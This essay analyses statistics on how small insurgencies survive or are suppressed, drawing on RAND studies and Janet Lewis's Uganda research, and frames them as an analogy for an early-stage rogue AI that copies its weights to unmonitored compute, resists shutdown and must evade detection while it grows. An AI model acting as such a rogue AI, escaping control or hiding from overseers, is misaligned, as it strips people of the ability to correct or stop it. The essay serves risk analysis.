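# Why small insurgencies grow or are suppressed, and what this suggests about a rogue AI

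## What an insurgency is and how its outcome is counted

An insurgency is an organised, violent campaign by a non-state group to overthrow a government, expel it from a territory or break away from it. Counterinsurgency is what the government and its allies do to defeat such a campaign. *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2010) describes insurgency as the most common form of armed conflict since at least 1949. The study comes from the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation that has produced some of the fullest statistics on how insurgencies end. RAND's broadest survey, *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010), covers 89 insurgencies with a median length of ten years. The earliest is the communist insurgency in China, and the latest began in southern Thailand in 2004.

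Connable and Libicki define insurgency broadly. They count a group as insurgent if it is armed, stands outside the government, and fights that government or an intervening force in order to topple the regime, drive out an occupier, win greater rights or gain independence. Many insurgents use guerrilla warfare, the hit-and-run fighting of small bands, because they are weak, but the definition covers any method of fighting. Their list includes Biafra, which tried to secede from Nigeria between 1967 and 1970 and whose army fought something close to a conventional war.

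A coup starts inside the state. Its leaders already control part of it, usually part of the army, and try to take the rest quickly. A riot can be as bloody as a rebellion, but no organisation continues it after the crowd goes home. Connable and Libicki set aside 51 conflicts, many because they looked more like coups, civil disturbances or spontaneous risings, and 25 of those ended within two years.

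The line between an insurgency and a terrorist campaign is harder to draw, and Connable and Libicki admit that theirs is subjective. They treat terrorism as a tactic that insurgents may or may not use. Their list includes the Provisional Irish Republican Army, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, but not its splinter group, the Real IRA. The difference seems to be popular support, since they argue that a violent remnant shunned by the population is little more than an isolated terrorist cell.

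By that test almost any rebellion looks like a terrorist cell at the start, and governments often dismiss young ones as bandits or terrorists. RAND calls a rebel group at this stage a proto-insurgency. It typically has no military structure and can take only limited action. Connable and Libicki left such groups out of their data, so their figures describe movements that had already outgrown the stage when governments could most easily overlook them.

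### The parties and what rebels need

Rebels and government do most of the fighting, and civilians live among them. There are often several rebel groups with different aims, which may fight the same government and then each other. In Angola, the war between two former independence movements, one of which had become the government, lasted more than twice as long as the earlier war against Portugal. The government is usually easy to identify, and in a colony it is the imperial ruler. The established government was plainly a party in 81 of the 89 wars. Afghanistan is one of the less clear cases. Connable and Libicki treat whoever held Kabul as the government, so they count the Taliban as rebels in the 1990s, as the government until 2001 and as rebels again afterwards.

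Civilians supply both sides with recruits, food, money and above all information. Many prefer to stay neutral for as long as they can, but late in a war, fear of ending up on the losing side may push them towards the likely winner. Foreign states can support either side. In 29 of the 89 wars, outsiders intervened significantly for the government, and in 20 of those they sent ground troops. Other states armed or sheltered the rebels.

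A sanctuary, or safe haven, is a place where rebels can rest, train and organise in reasonable safety from attack. It is voluntary when a neighbouring state allows it, involuntary when that state is too weak to prevent it, and internal when it lies inside the contested country, for instance in mountains or jungle. Outside support is money, arms, training, fighters or shelter that rebels get from a foreign state, a diaspora or another non-state group.

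Popular support is civilians' sympathy for the rebels or their cause. To code this, Connable and Libicki asked whether the group could have won an election in the region for which it was fighting, while Paul, Clarke and Grill asked which side the majority in the area of conflict wanted to win. RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010) defines tangible support as the ability to obtain and replenish personnel, materiel, financing, intelligence and sanctuary. Sympathetic villagers may provide this support, but it can also come from elsewhere. In Moldova in the early 1990s, most of the population backed the government, while the rebels drew their supplies mainly from abroad.

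These terms overlap. A foreign sponsor who provides a training camp gives outside support, sanctuary and tangible support at once, which makes it hard to attribute a victory to any one of them.

### Four kinds of ending

Connable and Libicki sort the wars in their study into four classes: government win, government loss, mixed, and ongoing or inconclusive. The researcher who examined each war chose its class.

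A government wins when it destroys the rebels' fighting core, their political structure or both. It may also win by political means with a few concessions, though Connable and Libicki acknowledge that little separates such a win from a mixed outcome. Their model case of a government win is Malaya, where the authorities wore down a communist insurgency between 1948 and 1960.

A government loses when the rebels overthrow it, take territory out of its control or achieve some other dramatic political success. The end tends to come fast, as it did in Cuba in 1959. In Afghanistan, Mohammad Najibullah's Soviet-backed government survived for more than two years after the Soviet withdrawal. Then in March 1992 General Abdul Rashid Dostum changed sides with his whole Uzbek militia, and the government did not recover.

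In a mixed outcome, each side gets only part of what it wanted. In Northern Ireland, for example, the Provisional IRA and the British state both recognised a stalemate after 25 years and negotiated. British informers inside the IRA had helped to create that stalemate.

The last class, "ongoing", holds wars that had not ended when the researchers collected their data in 2006, and a few in which it was unclear whether the remaining violence was still part of the insurgency. Sri Lanka's war against the separatist Tamil Tigers was in this class, but by 2009 the army had shattered the Tigers' military wing and their leader was dead. "Ongoing" therefore describes a war's state when the data were collected and does not predict its outcome. Finished wars can also restart. Peru had thoroughly beaten the Maoist guerrillas of the Shining Path by 1992, but they were back about ten years later.

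Paul, Clarke and Grill used a stricter procedure to classify each of their 30 wars as a win or a loss. They first asked whether the government had stayed in power and kept sovereignty over the disputed region. A government that had lost either could not have won outright. One that had kept both won if it had made no major concessions, such as sharing power. Outcomes in between were mixed, and the analyst for that war judged which side had done better.

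Ten of the 30 endings were mixed, and the two-way count recorded nine of them as government losses and one as a win. The win was El Salvador, where a settlement in 1992 ended a stalemate on terms that favoured the government. Connable and Libicki discuss the same war among the negotiated settlements. Cambodia, then called Kampuchea, was counted as a loss. Vietnam had invaded in 1978 and installed a government, but it withdrew its troops in 1989, and its clients later lost badly at the polls. However, the Khmer Rouge, the largest rebel group, also gained little from the settlement, and Vietnam achieved many of its more modest aims.

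### Winning the fighting and losing the war

Researchers can reasonably code the Algerian war as a French success or a French defeat, depending on whether they ask which side was stronger in the field or who governed the country afterwards. France had ostensibly defeated the National Liberation Front, the Algerian independence movement, in the 1950s, but Algeria was independent by 1962. Similarly, Britain had suppressed the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya well before the state of emergency formally ended in 1959, but it had left by 1963.

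Connable and Libicki write that "it is possible to lose while defeating or suppressing the insurgent cadre". Military signs were misleading during the Vietnam War, for example. In the year after the Tet Offensive of 1968, a wave of communist attacks, the number of defectors under a South Vietnamese and American amnesty programme rose from about 18,000 to more than 40,000. Many observers took this as evidence that the Vietcong, the southern insurgents, were falling apart, and some analysts still argue that the countryside was essentially pacified by 1972. But American willingness to go on fighting was collapsing over the same period, and the communists won completely in 1975.

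RAND mostly classifies wars by their political result, which is surely right if the question is who got what they fought for. But a government may then be counted as the loser for reasons that have little to do with how it fought. *Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) extended the earlier set of 30 wars to 71. To address this problem, it left eleven out of its statistics on the ground that the end of colonialism or apartheid had settled them. It left out one more because the outcome was unclear. The remaining 59 are easier to compare, but excluding the eleven required another judgement in hindsight: that wider historical change, not the rebels, had brought the government down.

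Mixed outcomes also affect percentages. A decisive case is an insurgency that ended in a clear win for one side. A concluded case is any insurgency that has ended, including those with mixed outcomes. Connable and Libicki have 54 decisive cases and 73 concluded ones, so their 26 rebel victories are 48 per cent of decisive cases but 36 per cent of concluded ones. They do not always keep this distinction clear. When they compare rebels who had sanctuary with rebels who had none, they call the wars "decided", but the two groups add up to 74, 20 more than the decisive cases on their list.

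### Why a correlation is not a cause

Two things correlate when they tend to occur together. Correlation is much easier to show than causation, and Connable and Libicki think it is nearly impossible to prove that any single action or event was the sole cause of an insurgency's outcome.

Outside support correlates with rebel victory. Foreign money and arms may help rebels win, but foreign states may also prefer to back rebels who already look likely to win. Or a third condition, such as a government with few allies at home or abroad, may make rebels both easier to sponsor and more likely to win. Because foreign states don't choose which rebels to support at random, the statistics alone cannot separate these explanations.

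The samples are also small. As a rough rule, Connable and Libicki look for a difference of about 20 per cent in outcomes before they believe it reflects more than chance. In a group of 20 wars, reclassifying one disputed case changes the rate by five percentage points, and many cases are disputed.

*Paths to Victory* has nearly 300 factors for each war, far more than it has wars, so some are bound to match the outcomes by chance. It reduced this risk by grouping the factors into 24 concepts drawn largely from earlier writing on counterinsurgency, though it also added new factors suggested by the case histories during the research.

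Hindsight can also bias the data. Many of the factors, such as how competent the rebels were or how popular the government was, are ratings made by people who generally knew how the war had gone. In 2006 RAND's analysts rated the Taliban as marginally competent. By 2010 Connable and Libicki wrote that this was certainly no longer true and had arguably been wrong at the time. If analysts rate a group as more competent once it starts to win, competence will correlate with victory whether or not it causes victory.

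Because the RAND studies share cases, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Paul, Clarke and Grill took their 30 wars from RAND's earlier list of 89, and *Paths to Victory* built on those 30. A causal claim is stronger when the histories of particular wars also show how the cause worked, such as who cut off the supplies, what the rebels then ran out of, and what they did next. Even a sound average is little help in predicting the next war. If the median insurgency lasts ten years, any given one may still be much shorter or longer.

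### The comparison with a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends outside the control of its developer or any lawful operator. It would need compute, the chips and data centres on which AI systems run. Because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, it could in principle copy itself to other machines. Unmonitored compute is compute where it could run unnoticed by anyone who would stop it. The Washington Times (March 2025) reported that RAND had warned lawmakers about an AI that breaks out of its confinement, acts across cyberspace and in the extreme case resists attempts to turn it off. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) then described a crisis exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which players advised the US president during a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents. One week into the scenario, the agents had spread through digital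 systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and many players thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. The comparison with a small insurgency applies earlier, when a rogue AI would have only a few copies and little compute. Like a rebel band with a few rifles, it would be far weaker than its opponent and would have to avoid destruction while it grew.

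## How often small rebel movements win

Connable and Libicki write that "most insurgencies fail" because even a feeble state is usually stronger and better organised than the insurgents. But in the 89 wars they studied, governments won 28 and lost 26, while 19 had a mixed outcome and 16 were still unresolved in 2006. The claim and the counts are consistent if most failed rebellions end too early to be included in their list, and there is good evidence that they do.

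### How RAND chose its wars

Connable and Libicki started from a list of 127 insurgencies that the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin published in 2003. The list includes only conflicts between a state and an organised group that wanted to take over the government, take power in a region or change policy by force. The fighting also had to kill a total of at least 1,000 people, with an average of at least 100 a year and at least 100 deaths on each side. The campaign by the Basque separatist group ETA in Spain is not on the list because it never reached the yearly figure.

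The Fearon-Laitin data stop in 1999. Connable and Libicki added eleven conflicts that passed 1,000 deaths after that, plus Namibia's independence war and the campaign of the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group in Uruguay. They also split one Philippine conflict into two and merged two Tibetan ones. Subtracting the 51 conflicts they set aside leaves 89.

In 2006, RAND's analysts answered two surveys about each war. The spring survey focused on why the government had won or lost, and the autumn survey on how the war ended. Most of the analysts already knew the region or the war. Connable and Libicki converted the differently worded answers to a common scale of high, medium and low, and tended to score a factor near the middle when nobody knew much about it. This is reasonable, but it probably blurs some real differences between wars.

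Rebels who win don't seem to do it by simply holding out. Only 14 of the 73 concluded cases lasted more than 16 years. Of the 12 that lasted more than 20 years, governments won seven and rebels won three. The sample is small, but it doesn't support the common idea that time is always on the insurgent's side.

### Movements that started small

Connable and Libicki also recorded how each movement began. Many started with more than a few conspirators. Some rebels had served in a fallen government, as in Iraq after 2003, and others took over an organisation left from an earlier war. In Biafra, the rebels already ran a regional government. The outcomes divide as follows.

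| How the movement began | Government won | Mixed | Government lost | Ongoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or unorganised | 19 | 6 | 17 | 9 | 51 |
| Large or organised | 9 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 38 |

The accompanying text gives totals of 52 and 37. A second table in the same appendix also gives 51 and 38, so the error is probably in the text. A difference of one case does not matter here.

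Rebels who started small won 17 of 36 decisive cases (47 per cent), and those who started large won nine of 18 (50 per cent). If mixed outcomes are included, small starters won more often, with 17 victories in 42 concluded cases (40 per cent) against nine in 31 (29 per cent). This gap arises because large starters compromised more often. Their wars had mixed outcomes in 42 per cent of concluded cases, compared with 14 per cent for small starters. Perhaps governments negotiate more readily with rebels who already hold something worth bargaining over, although the data in the table are not enough to confirm that.

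The small starters' success rate would fall to 33 per cent if governments won all nine ongoing wars, and rise to 51 per cent if the rebels won them all. Among the wars that were unresolved in 2006, the Tamil Tigers have since lost theirs, and the Taliban won theirs, retaking Kabul in 2021.

RAND concluded that governments won about as often as they lost, whether or not the rebels had started small. Its press release on the study added that weak insurgencies had won half of the decided cases. These figures cover only movements that were already party to a war deadly enough to be listed, so they don't show that a handful of armed people with a grievance has a roughly even chance against a state.

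### Cuba and its imitators

No rebel victory did more to encourage this kind of optimism than Fidel Castro's. His campaign against the Cuban president, Fulgencio Batista, began in 1953 and for years came nowhere near toppling him. In March 1958 the United States withdrew its political and military support from Batista, whose army was already demoralised. In late June Batista launched a last big offensive, Operation Verano. According to Connable and Libicki, Batista had between 30,000 and 40,000 soldiers, and Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters.

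By early July Castro's men had struck several well-publicised blows against the army columns and were still intact. They had not destroyed the army, and at one point they had to withdraw. But the other rebel groups then signed a pact accepting Castro's leadership, and soldiers began to desert or change sides in large numbers. Castro counter-attacked at the end of the summer and set off a second wave of desertions. Batista gave up power on 1 January 1959.

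The ratio of more than 100 soldiers to each rebel somewhat exaggerates how unlikely the victory was, since the 300 rebels do not include other rebel groups or the civilians who helped them, and many of the 30,000 or more soldiers turned out to be unwilling to fight. Castro's band survived until the state collapsed, but it is much less clear that it could have brought down a government whose army was willing to fight for it.

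Ernesto "Che" Guevara, one of Castro's commanders, and the French writer Régis Debray concluded from the Cuban revolution that a small band, which they called a *foco*, could set off a general uprising by its own attacks. The band was to keep moving and avoid depending on fixed bases. Connable and Libicki judge that the theory worked only in the mountains of Cuba. Guevara tried to repeat the method in Bolivia, but Bolivian soldiers captured and killed him in 1967.

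Connable and Libicki cite an estimate that every Latin American rising on the Cuban model failed, so completely that not even the names survive. That is too sweeping if it includes Nicaragua's Sandinistas, who looked to Cuba and overthrew Anastasio Somoza in 1979. Still, the lost names matter because most attempts to copy Castro's success are missing from the data. His war is one of the 89, but a band that the police rounded up in its first month left no war for anyone to list.

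### Two kinds of missing case

Survivorship bias is the error of judging all attempts by those that lasted long enough to be recorded. Connable and Libicki acknowledge in their appendix on method that it may skew their results, because many proto-insurgencies die before they reach the threshold for inclusion. They give the example of independence movements. Most of those in their data succeeded, but the data omit the movements that never gathered enough momentum to be listed.

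The 51 conflicts removed from the study had already killed enough people to be on the Fearon-Laitin list, so they were not failed beginnings in the same sense. But they were mostly short: 25 ended within two years, compared with only 11 of the 73 concluded wars that stayed in the study. Removing them therefore made the typical insurgency look longer.

Several of the 51 were rebel successes, some of them very quick. They include the Costa Rican civil war of 1948, the Bolivian revolution of 1952, the overthrow of the Shah of Iran in 1979 and the National Resistance Army's war in Uganda, which brought Yoweri Museveni to power in 1986. A few others had no end date. Counting all 51 as government victories would cut the rebels' share of concluded cases from 36 per cent to about 21 per cent, but it would misclassify these cases. We can't tell whether the 51 would raise or lower the rebels' share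 without checking each one.

### The chance of winning from the start

What a founder of a rebel group would want to know is the chance of winning from the first day. That chance has two parts:

chance of winning from founding = chance of surviving to be counted × chance of winning once counted

RAND's table supplies the second part, 17 out of 42. The first part needs a count of every group that formed, including those that died almost at once, and hardly anyone has made one. In *How Insurgency Begins*, the political scientist Janet Lewis did so for Uganda, looking for every rebel group formed there since 1986. She carried out more than 230 interviews with rebels, officials and villagers. An amnesty law let former rebels talk openly, so she could ask them about groups that had left almost no written record.

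Lewis found 16 groups, but there are two sets of figures for how many survived. *Initiating Insurgency*, a poster she made as a doctoral student at Harvard, reports that 12 of the 16 became "viable" and four failed in the initial stages. She counted a group as viable if it kept a base on the country's territory for three months with at least 100 troops.

The book has the numbers the other way round. Only four groups became viable threats: the Lord's Resistance Army, the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces. The other 12 could not hold a base in Uganda for more than a month or two before the army destroyed them or drove them over a border. The poster almost certainly has the two figures swapped. A stricter definition in the book is unlikely to explain the difference, because *Kinship and insurgency* (2020), an account of a talk Lewis gave in the year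 the book appeared, uses the same thresholds of three months and 100 troops and also lists four survivors and 12 failures.

The mistake triples the estimated chance that a newly founded group will win. The poster's numbers give 12/16 × 17/42, or about 30 per cent, while the correct ones give 4/16 × 17/42, or about 10 per cent.

Even 10 per cent is probably too high. The multiplication is strictly valid only if "surviving" in the first part means the same as "being counted" in the second, and a group with 100 troops and a three-month-old base is still far from fighting a war that kills 1,000 people. Only two of Lewis's 16 groups, the Lord's Resistance Army and the Allied Democratic Forces, are among RAND's 89 cases. The UCDP/PRIO dataset, kept by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has a lower threshold, 25 recorded battle deaths in a year, and includes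 seven of the 16 groups. At least three of those seven must therefore have fought hard enough to be recorded without ever holding a base for long.

According to a PRIO review of her book, Lewis also identified 83 armed groups in a wider region, central and eastern Africa, between 1997 and 2015, and only 32 per cent of them appear in UCDP/PRIO. The table below multiplies each of these survival rates by 17/42.

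| What counts as surviving | Groups that did | Chance of winning from founding |
|---|---|---|
| Entering RAND's list of wars (Uganda) | 2 of 16 | 5% |
| Holding a base for three months with 100 troops (Uganda) | 4 of 16 | 10% |
| Entering UCDP/PRIO (central and eastern Africa) | 32% of 83 | 13% |
| Entering UCDP/PRIO (Uganda) | 7 of 16 | 18% |

The first row is the closest match to RAND's own threshold, but it is based on two groups. The last two rows are too high because they apply a success rate from large wars to groups that may have fought only a few skirmishes. The most defensible estimate seems to be between one in 20 and one in ten.

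### How far to trust the estimate

Sixteen groups is a very small sample, and it was not random, since all of them formed in one country and faced the same government. Even if they had been a random draw from all new rebel groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that survived, four of 16, would run from about 7 to 52 per cent, and the final estimate would run from about 3 to 21 per cent.

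Uganda may also have been an easier place than most for a rebel group to start. Lewis limits her argument mainly to the rural areas of weak states, where she says a new group's survival depends on whether civilians tell the government about it. If stronger states get more information from villagers, they should catch more groups early, which would lower a new group's chances of surviving and of eventually winning.

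The success rate in the second half of the formula also has a problem, because it includes wars from the end of empire and few colonies remain. In RAND's data, eight of the rebel victories came in wars for independence or majority rule, and the only such war a government won was against the Mau Mau in Kenya. Without these wars, the share of concluded cases that rebels won falls from 36 to just under 30 per cent. If the rate for movements that started small fell in proportion, it would drop from 10 to about 8 per cent.

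The estimate may also be too low, for two reasons. First, the formula assumes that uncounted groups never win, but the short revolutions among the 51 omitted conflicts show that some do. If one in 20 uncounted groups won, the estimate would rise by nearly four percentage points. Second, the formula treats mixed outcomes as failures, though a movement that wanted autonomy and got half of it might not consider that a failure. Counting the six mixed outcomes as successes raises the estimate from 10 to 14 per cent.

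Uganda's record is a rough check. None of the 16 groups overthrew the government, and the president who seized power in 1986 was still in office when Lewis wrote. If each group had a 30 per cent chance of winning, 16 failures in a row would happen about once in 300 tries. At 10 per cent, they would happen almost one time in five, and at 5 per cent a little less than half the time. This assumes that the attempts were independent, which is doubtful, because an army that has learnt to crush one group is better prepared for the next. The count also starts in 1986, just after the National Resistance Army had won. Starting five years earlier would have added at least one winner.

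### Size and victory among terrorist groups

Another RAND study, *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), examined a larger but different kind of sample, 648 terrorist groups that were active at some time between 1968 and 2006. The study had no minimum number of deaths for inclusion, and nearly two-thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members. The data should therefore include many groups that would never have made the list of 89 wars.

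By 2006, 244 of the groups were still active and 136 had splintered, with members who went on to fight under other names. The other 268 had ended and their violence had stopped. Of these, 114 had turned to ordinary politics, 107 had lost their key members to the police, 20 had been defeated by military force, and 27 had achieved their goals. So 10 per cent of the groups that ended completely had won, or about 7 per cent if the splintered groups are counted as failures, which they surely were for the organisations themselves.

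This 10 per cent figure does not confirm the other one, because many terrorist groups wanted far less than a rebel army does. Almost 30 per cent of the small ones sought only a change of policy, and no group that sought social revolution or a multinational empire won. Jones and Libicki also conclude that terrorism had little or nothing to do with most of the victories. Their figures do at least show that the odds of winning are no longer even once the count includes many small groups.

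Groups with at least 1,000 members won more than a quarter of the time, while smaller groups rarely won. Policing explains part of the difference, because it worked well against the smaller groups but almost never against the larger ones. The United Freedom Front, for instance, claimed about ten bombings around New York in the early 1980s, but by 1985 the authorities had arrested all seven of its known members.

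However, Jones and Libicki measured each group at its peak. A group that began with a dozen people and won with 20,000 counts as very large in their data, so the finding is compatible with every winner having started small. It more or less rules out winning while still small. In their statistical analysis, peak size was by far the best single predictor of how groups fared, accounting for 32 per cent of the variation, while all the other factors together added only two percentage points. But it is not clear that size produces success. Jones and Libicki warn that a group which lasts longer has more time to recruit. Some groups may have become large because they were surviving for other reasons.

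Survivorship bias affects this data too. Jones and Libicki used a database of incidents drawn from news reports, and until 1998 the database covered only international attacks. A small group in a poor country with few journalists could easily form and disappear without being recorded. The true success rate for very small groups is presumably even lower.

### The falling win rate of states

However, *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009), a well-known study of 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005, found that states have become much worse at defeating insurgents. The great powers defeated insurgents in about 81 per cent of cases before the First World War and 40 per cent after it. For other states, the figure fell from 80 per cent to 33 per cent.

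These numbers are fairly close to those in RAND's later study, where governments won 28 of the 73 concluded wars, or 38 per cent. They are close even though the two teams chose their cases differently. Lyall and Wilson, for example, required a guerrilla strategy, which excluded rebellions that fought mainly as conventional armies.

Lyall and Wilson coded a win only when the state destroyed the insurgent organisation or ended the war without political concessions. If the state granted some of the rebels' demands, they coded the war as a draw, and their trend line groups draws with losses. Part of the decline in state wins may therefore be a rise in compromise. RAND's data suggest the same for recent decades. Connable and Libicki found no trend since 1945 in how often governments won relative to how often they lost, but more wars now have a mixed outcome. Only five of about 40 concluded wars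 that began before 1976 had one, compared with nine of about 20 that began after 1985.

Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline mainly to the mechanisation of armies. Nineteenth-century soldiers took their food from the local population, usually by force, and so learnt who lived where and who was helping the rebels. A motorised army brings its supplies with it and learns much less. Across their cases, states with more mechanised forces were more likely to lose, as were occupying powers and states whose opponents had outside support. Mechanisation plausibly contributed to the decline, but it spread in the same century in which colonial rule lost its legitimacy, and the effects of the two are hard to separate completely.

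The decline is also weaker evidence about new groups than it appears. Every war in the dataset had at least 1,000 battle deaths, so the comparison across centuries covers only rebels who had already become formidable. Lyall and Wilson found 105 cases from before 1900 and say that this is surely an undercount, particularly where a state wiped out the insurgents and their whole society. Including those missing wars would make nineteenth-century states look even more successful. No count like Lewis's exists for nineteenth-century groups that died out before any large war began, so we can't tell whether a newly founded band has better prospects today than it would have had in 1850.

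## How new rebel groups survive their first months

Twelve of the 16 Ugandan groups failed almost at once, and four lasted. Lewis attributes the difference mainly to whether the people who lived nearby kept quiet about the group. In her doctoral thesis, *How Rebellion Begins* (2012), she argued that founders need only a few people at first, and that their main problem is keeping the government from hearing about the group. Most earlier scholars saw starting a rebellion as a collective action problem, in which founders must get many people to join something dangerous when each would rather leave it to others.

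### Keeping the secret

The theory applies to weak states, which have little presence outside the capital. A few people can start an armed group there with little risk of being noticed, so attempts are common. Museveni began his own rebellion with 26 men. Lewis and the political scientist Jennifer Larson report in *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks* (2014) that most of the former rebel leaders Lewis interviewed cited his success as a reason to think they could win too.

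A new group usually has few weapons and little money. Even a weak army can destroy it once soldiers know who its leaders are and where they sleep. Villagers are the first to learn of the group, because they see armed strangers in the forest or come across the remains of a fire. If even a few of them tell the government, the group may not survive.

Rebels at this stage can't easily frighten people into silence because they can't find out who has talked, so they try to win people over instead. A night raid on a remote police post takes few resources, brings in guns and gives the rebels something to boast about. Villagers can't check how strong the rebels are, so rumours matter a great deal. *Initiating Insurgency* quotes a rebel intelligence officer who told Lewis, "It is important to create the impression of strength."

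Villagers who expect the rebels to win and think their cause is just have less reason to report them. Even the Lord's Resistance Army, which by one estimate later abducted 25,000 children, began by trying to win villagers over with songs and friendly talk. Lewis expects rebels to use more force against civilians once they have their own informers and enough fighters to punish people. By then the rebels are much harder to destroy, so the government needs informers to report them earlier.

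### Where groups formed and which survived

Lewis counted the groups using documents from Uganda's Amnesty Commission and about 14 months of fieldwork between 2009 and 2011. She included a group if it had a command structure and had attacked the state or made explicit plans to do so. Larson and Lewis used thresholds of three months and 100 troops for viability, and report that their results do not depend on these exact numbers.

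The groups started all over the country, some close to the capital. Larson and Lewis tested whether the counties where they formed differed from the others in terrain, distance from a border, poverty, state strength, ethnic mix or exclusion from central government. No factor was significant even at the 15 per cent level, and Larson and Lewis conclude that the locations followed no clear pattern. But with so few groups, a factor could have a moderate effect and still not be statistically significant.

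Rebel groups that became viable came from areas that were, on average, less ethnically mixed than those where groups failed. Larson and Lewis measured this mix as the chance that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups, which averaged 0.20 where groups became viable and 0.47 where they failed. A one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction, gives a 3 per cent probability of so large a gap arising by chance. A two-tailed test would roughly double that probability, which would miss the conventional 5 per cent threshold. All four viable groups came from fairly homogeneous areas, but *Kinship and insurgency* reports that Lewis considers homogeneity necessary for survival, not sufficient.

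Outside sponsors gave the groups little or nothing for at least their first two years, so foreign backing can't explain which ones survived their first months.

### Kinship and rumour

One possible explanation is that people of the same ethnic group share a grievance and protect rebels who share it. Larson and Lewis instead point to how news travels. In much of rural Uganda, people marry outside their clan but inside their ethnic group, and wives keep visiting their birth families. Where one ethnic group occupies a large area, these marriages connect clans dozens of miles apart. Along old migration routes, small ethnic groups settled side by side and seldom intermarried, so family networks there are fragmented.

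Larson and Lewis set out the argument as a mathematical game, and published a later version in *Rumors, Kinship Networks, and Rebel Group Formation* (2018). Villagers repeatedly meet in random pairs and can cooperate or cheat. A cheat gains in the short run, but the victim tells friends and relatives, and anyone who hears the story refuses to cooperate with the cheat for the next T meetings. Gossip passes along each link with probability ε, so it reaches someone ℓ links away with probability ε^ℓ. With ε at 0.9, that is 81 per cent at two links and 59 per cent at five.

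Rebels then arrive and tell a trusted contact that the village will benefit if they win, and that keeping their secret is the right thing to do. This message spreads along the same links and weakens in the same way. Next, the government offers every villager a reward for information. The village may be better off if everyone stays silent, but each person would do better still by taking the reward while the others say nothing. The people who have heard the rebels' message therefore treat informing as a form of cheating and punish it. In a fully connected village, the secret is safe if, for every villager,

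γ ≤ [δ^T × (1 + β) / (n − 1)] × Σ ε^(ℓ − 1) + b × m

γ is the reward, and the first term on the right is an informer's expected punishment. There are n villagers, the informer loses 1 + β each time a neighbour refuses to cooperate, and δ^T discounts that loss because it can be up to T meetings away. The sum runs over all the other villagers and gives more weight to those who are fewer links away. In the last term, b is what the villager hopes to gain from a rebel victory, and m is how much one informer reduces the chance of that victory.

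Rebels therefore do best where short chains of relatives connect everybody. If the network is split into separate groups, the message never reaches some of them, and their members take the reward for informing without fear of punishment. In the model, if a district has 1,000 people and the rebels' contact belongs to a connected group of 600, the other 400 all inform.

The villagers in this model need not have wanted a rebellion beforehand, but Larson and Lewis assume that the story being spread favours the rebels and that those who hear it accept it. A close-knit network could spread a story about the rebels' incompetence just as quickly.

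Larson and Lewis tested how news spreads in two Ugandan villages, one homogeneous and one mixed. In each, they planted the news that any adult who came to an event in three days and took a survey would receive a valuable block of soap. More than eight times as many people heard about it in the homogeneous village, even though the mixed village had a denser network of ties, according to the American Journal of Political Science's *Author Summary* (2016). Larson and Lewis suggest that people in the mixed village were slightly reluctant to pass news to members of other groups, and that many small hesitations added up. The result comes from a single pair of villages, and other differences between them could have contributed. News of free soap is also much safer to repeat than news of armed men in the forest.

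### Two rebellions in eastern Uganda

Larson and Lewis also compared two groups that started in eastern Uganda in 1987. The Uganda People's Army (UPA) formed in Teso, where 91 per cent of the inhabitants were Iteso in the 1948 census. It ran its bases for about six months without serious challenge, and at its height it had well over 1,000 men. When soldiers asked where the rebels were, villagers answered "mam ajeni", meaning "I don't know". Fight Obote Back Again (FOBA) formed to the south in Bukedi, on an old migration route, where people speak about ten dialects from three language groups. It never held a base in Uganda for more than a few weeks. The army kept hearing about its meetings and captured its leader in September 1988.

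Lewis interviewed 34 people near the UPA's first base, and 28 of them had first heard of the group from another villager. In Bukedi the figure was 16 out of 31, and more people there had first learnt of the rebels by seeing them or their traces. This fits the theory, but it measures how news spread, not whether villagers informed on the rebels. People may also talk more about a group because it is doing well, and the interviews took place more than 20 years after the events. The evidence on informing is what rebels, officers and villagers remembered, although people who had fought on opposite sides gave much the same account.

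Geography should have favoured FOBA, since Teso, where the UPA fought, is flatter, less forested and further from the border. Christopher Merriman's *Kinship and insurgency* objects that Lewis ignores ideology. FOBA was fighting to bring back a deposed president, Milton Obote, and this surely affected how people saw it. However, two former commanders under Obote founded the UPA, so the two groups' origins were more alike than their names suggest.

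Ethnic exclusion is harder to rule out. Larson and Lewis say neither area was notably under-represented in government. But by their figures the Iteso, whose rebellion grew, were about 6 per cent of the population and held 3.2 per cent of cabinet seats, about half their proportional share. The Samia and the Japadhola, who supplied much of the early leadership of FOBA, the rebellion that failed, were 1.1 and 1.5 per cent of the population. Each also held 3.2 per cent of seats, two to three times their proportional share. This evidence is thin too, since one minister in a cabinet of 31 would be 3.2 per cent.

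Lindemann (2011), in *Increased territorial power-sharing*, argues that Uganda's civil wars emerged among excluded peoples in the north, and counts three rebellions in Acholiland, home of the most marginalised ethnic group. Two of Lewis's four viable rebel groups, the Lord's Resistance Army and the Holy Spirit Movement, came from there. If Lindemann is right, both groups emerged in an area that was excluded as well as homogeneous, and four viable groups are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions.

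Lewis's best reply is that some of the grievances used to explain a rebellion arose after it began. The UPA rebellion started several months before the worst cattle raids by the neighbouring Karamojong, though many people now explain it by those raids and the government's failure to stop them. One UPA leader even suggested that the rebels had been complicit in some of the raids. A researcher who studied only the rebellions that grew large would find plenty of grievances and could easily mistake a result of the fighting for its cause. In *How Does Ethnic Rebellion Start* (2016), Lewis argues that ethnic mobilisation was unimportant when the Ugandan groups formed and mattered only afterwards.

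In *Janet I. Lewis. How Insurgency Begins* (2024), a review of Lewis's book, the political scientist Daniel Douek finds her treatment of ethnicity unconvincing. He argues that ethnic ties do more than carry information, because shared memories and traditions create solidarity. He is probably right that someone who hides a cousin from the army is acting partly out of loyalty. Such loyalty would produce the same correlation between ethnic homogeneity and survival as the spread of information would, and we can't use the Ugandan data to separate the two explanations.

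### Why governments react late

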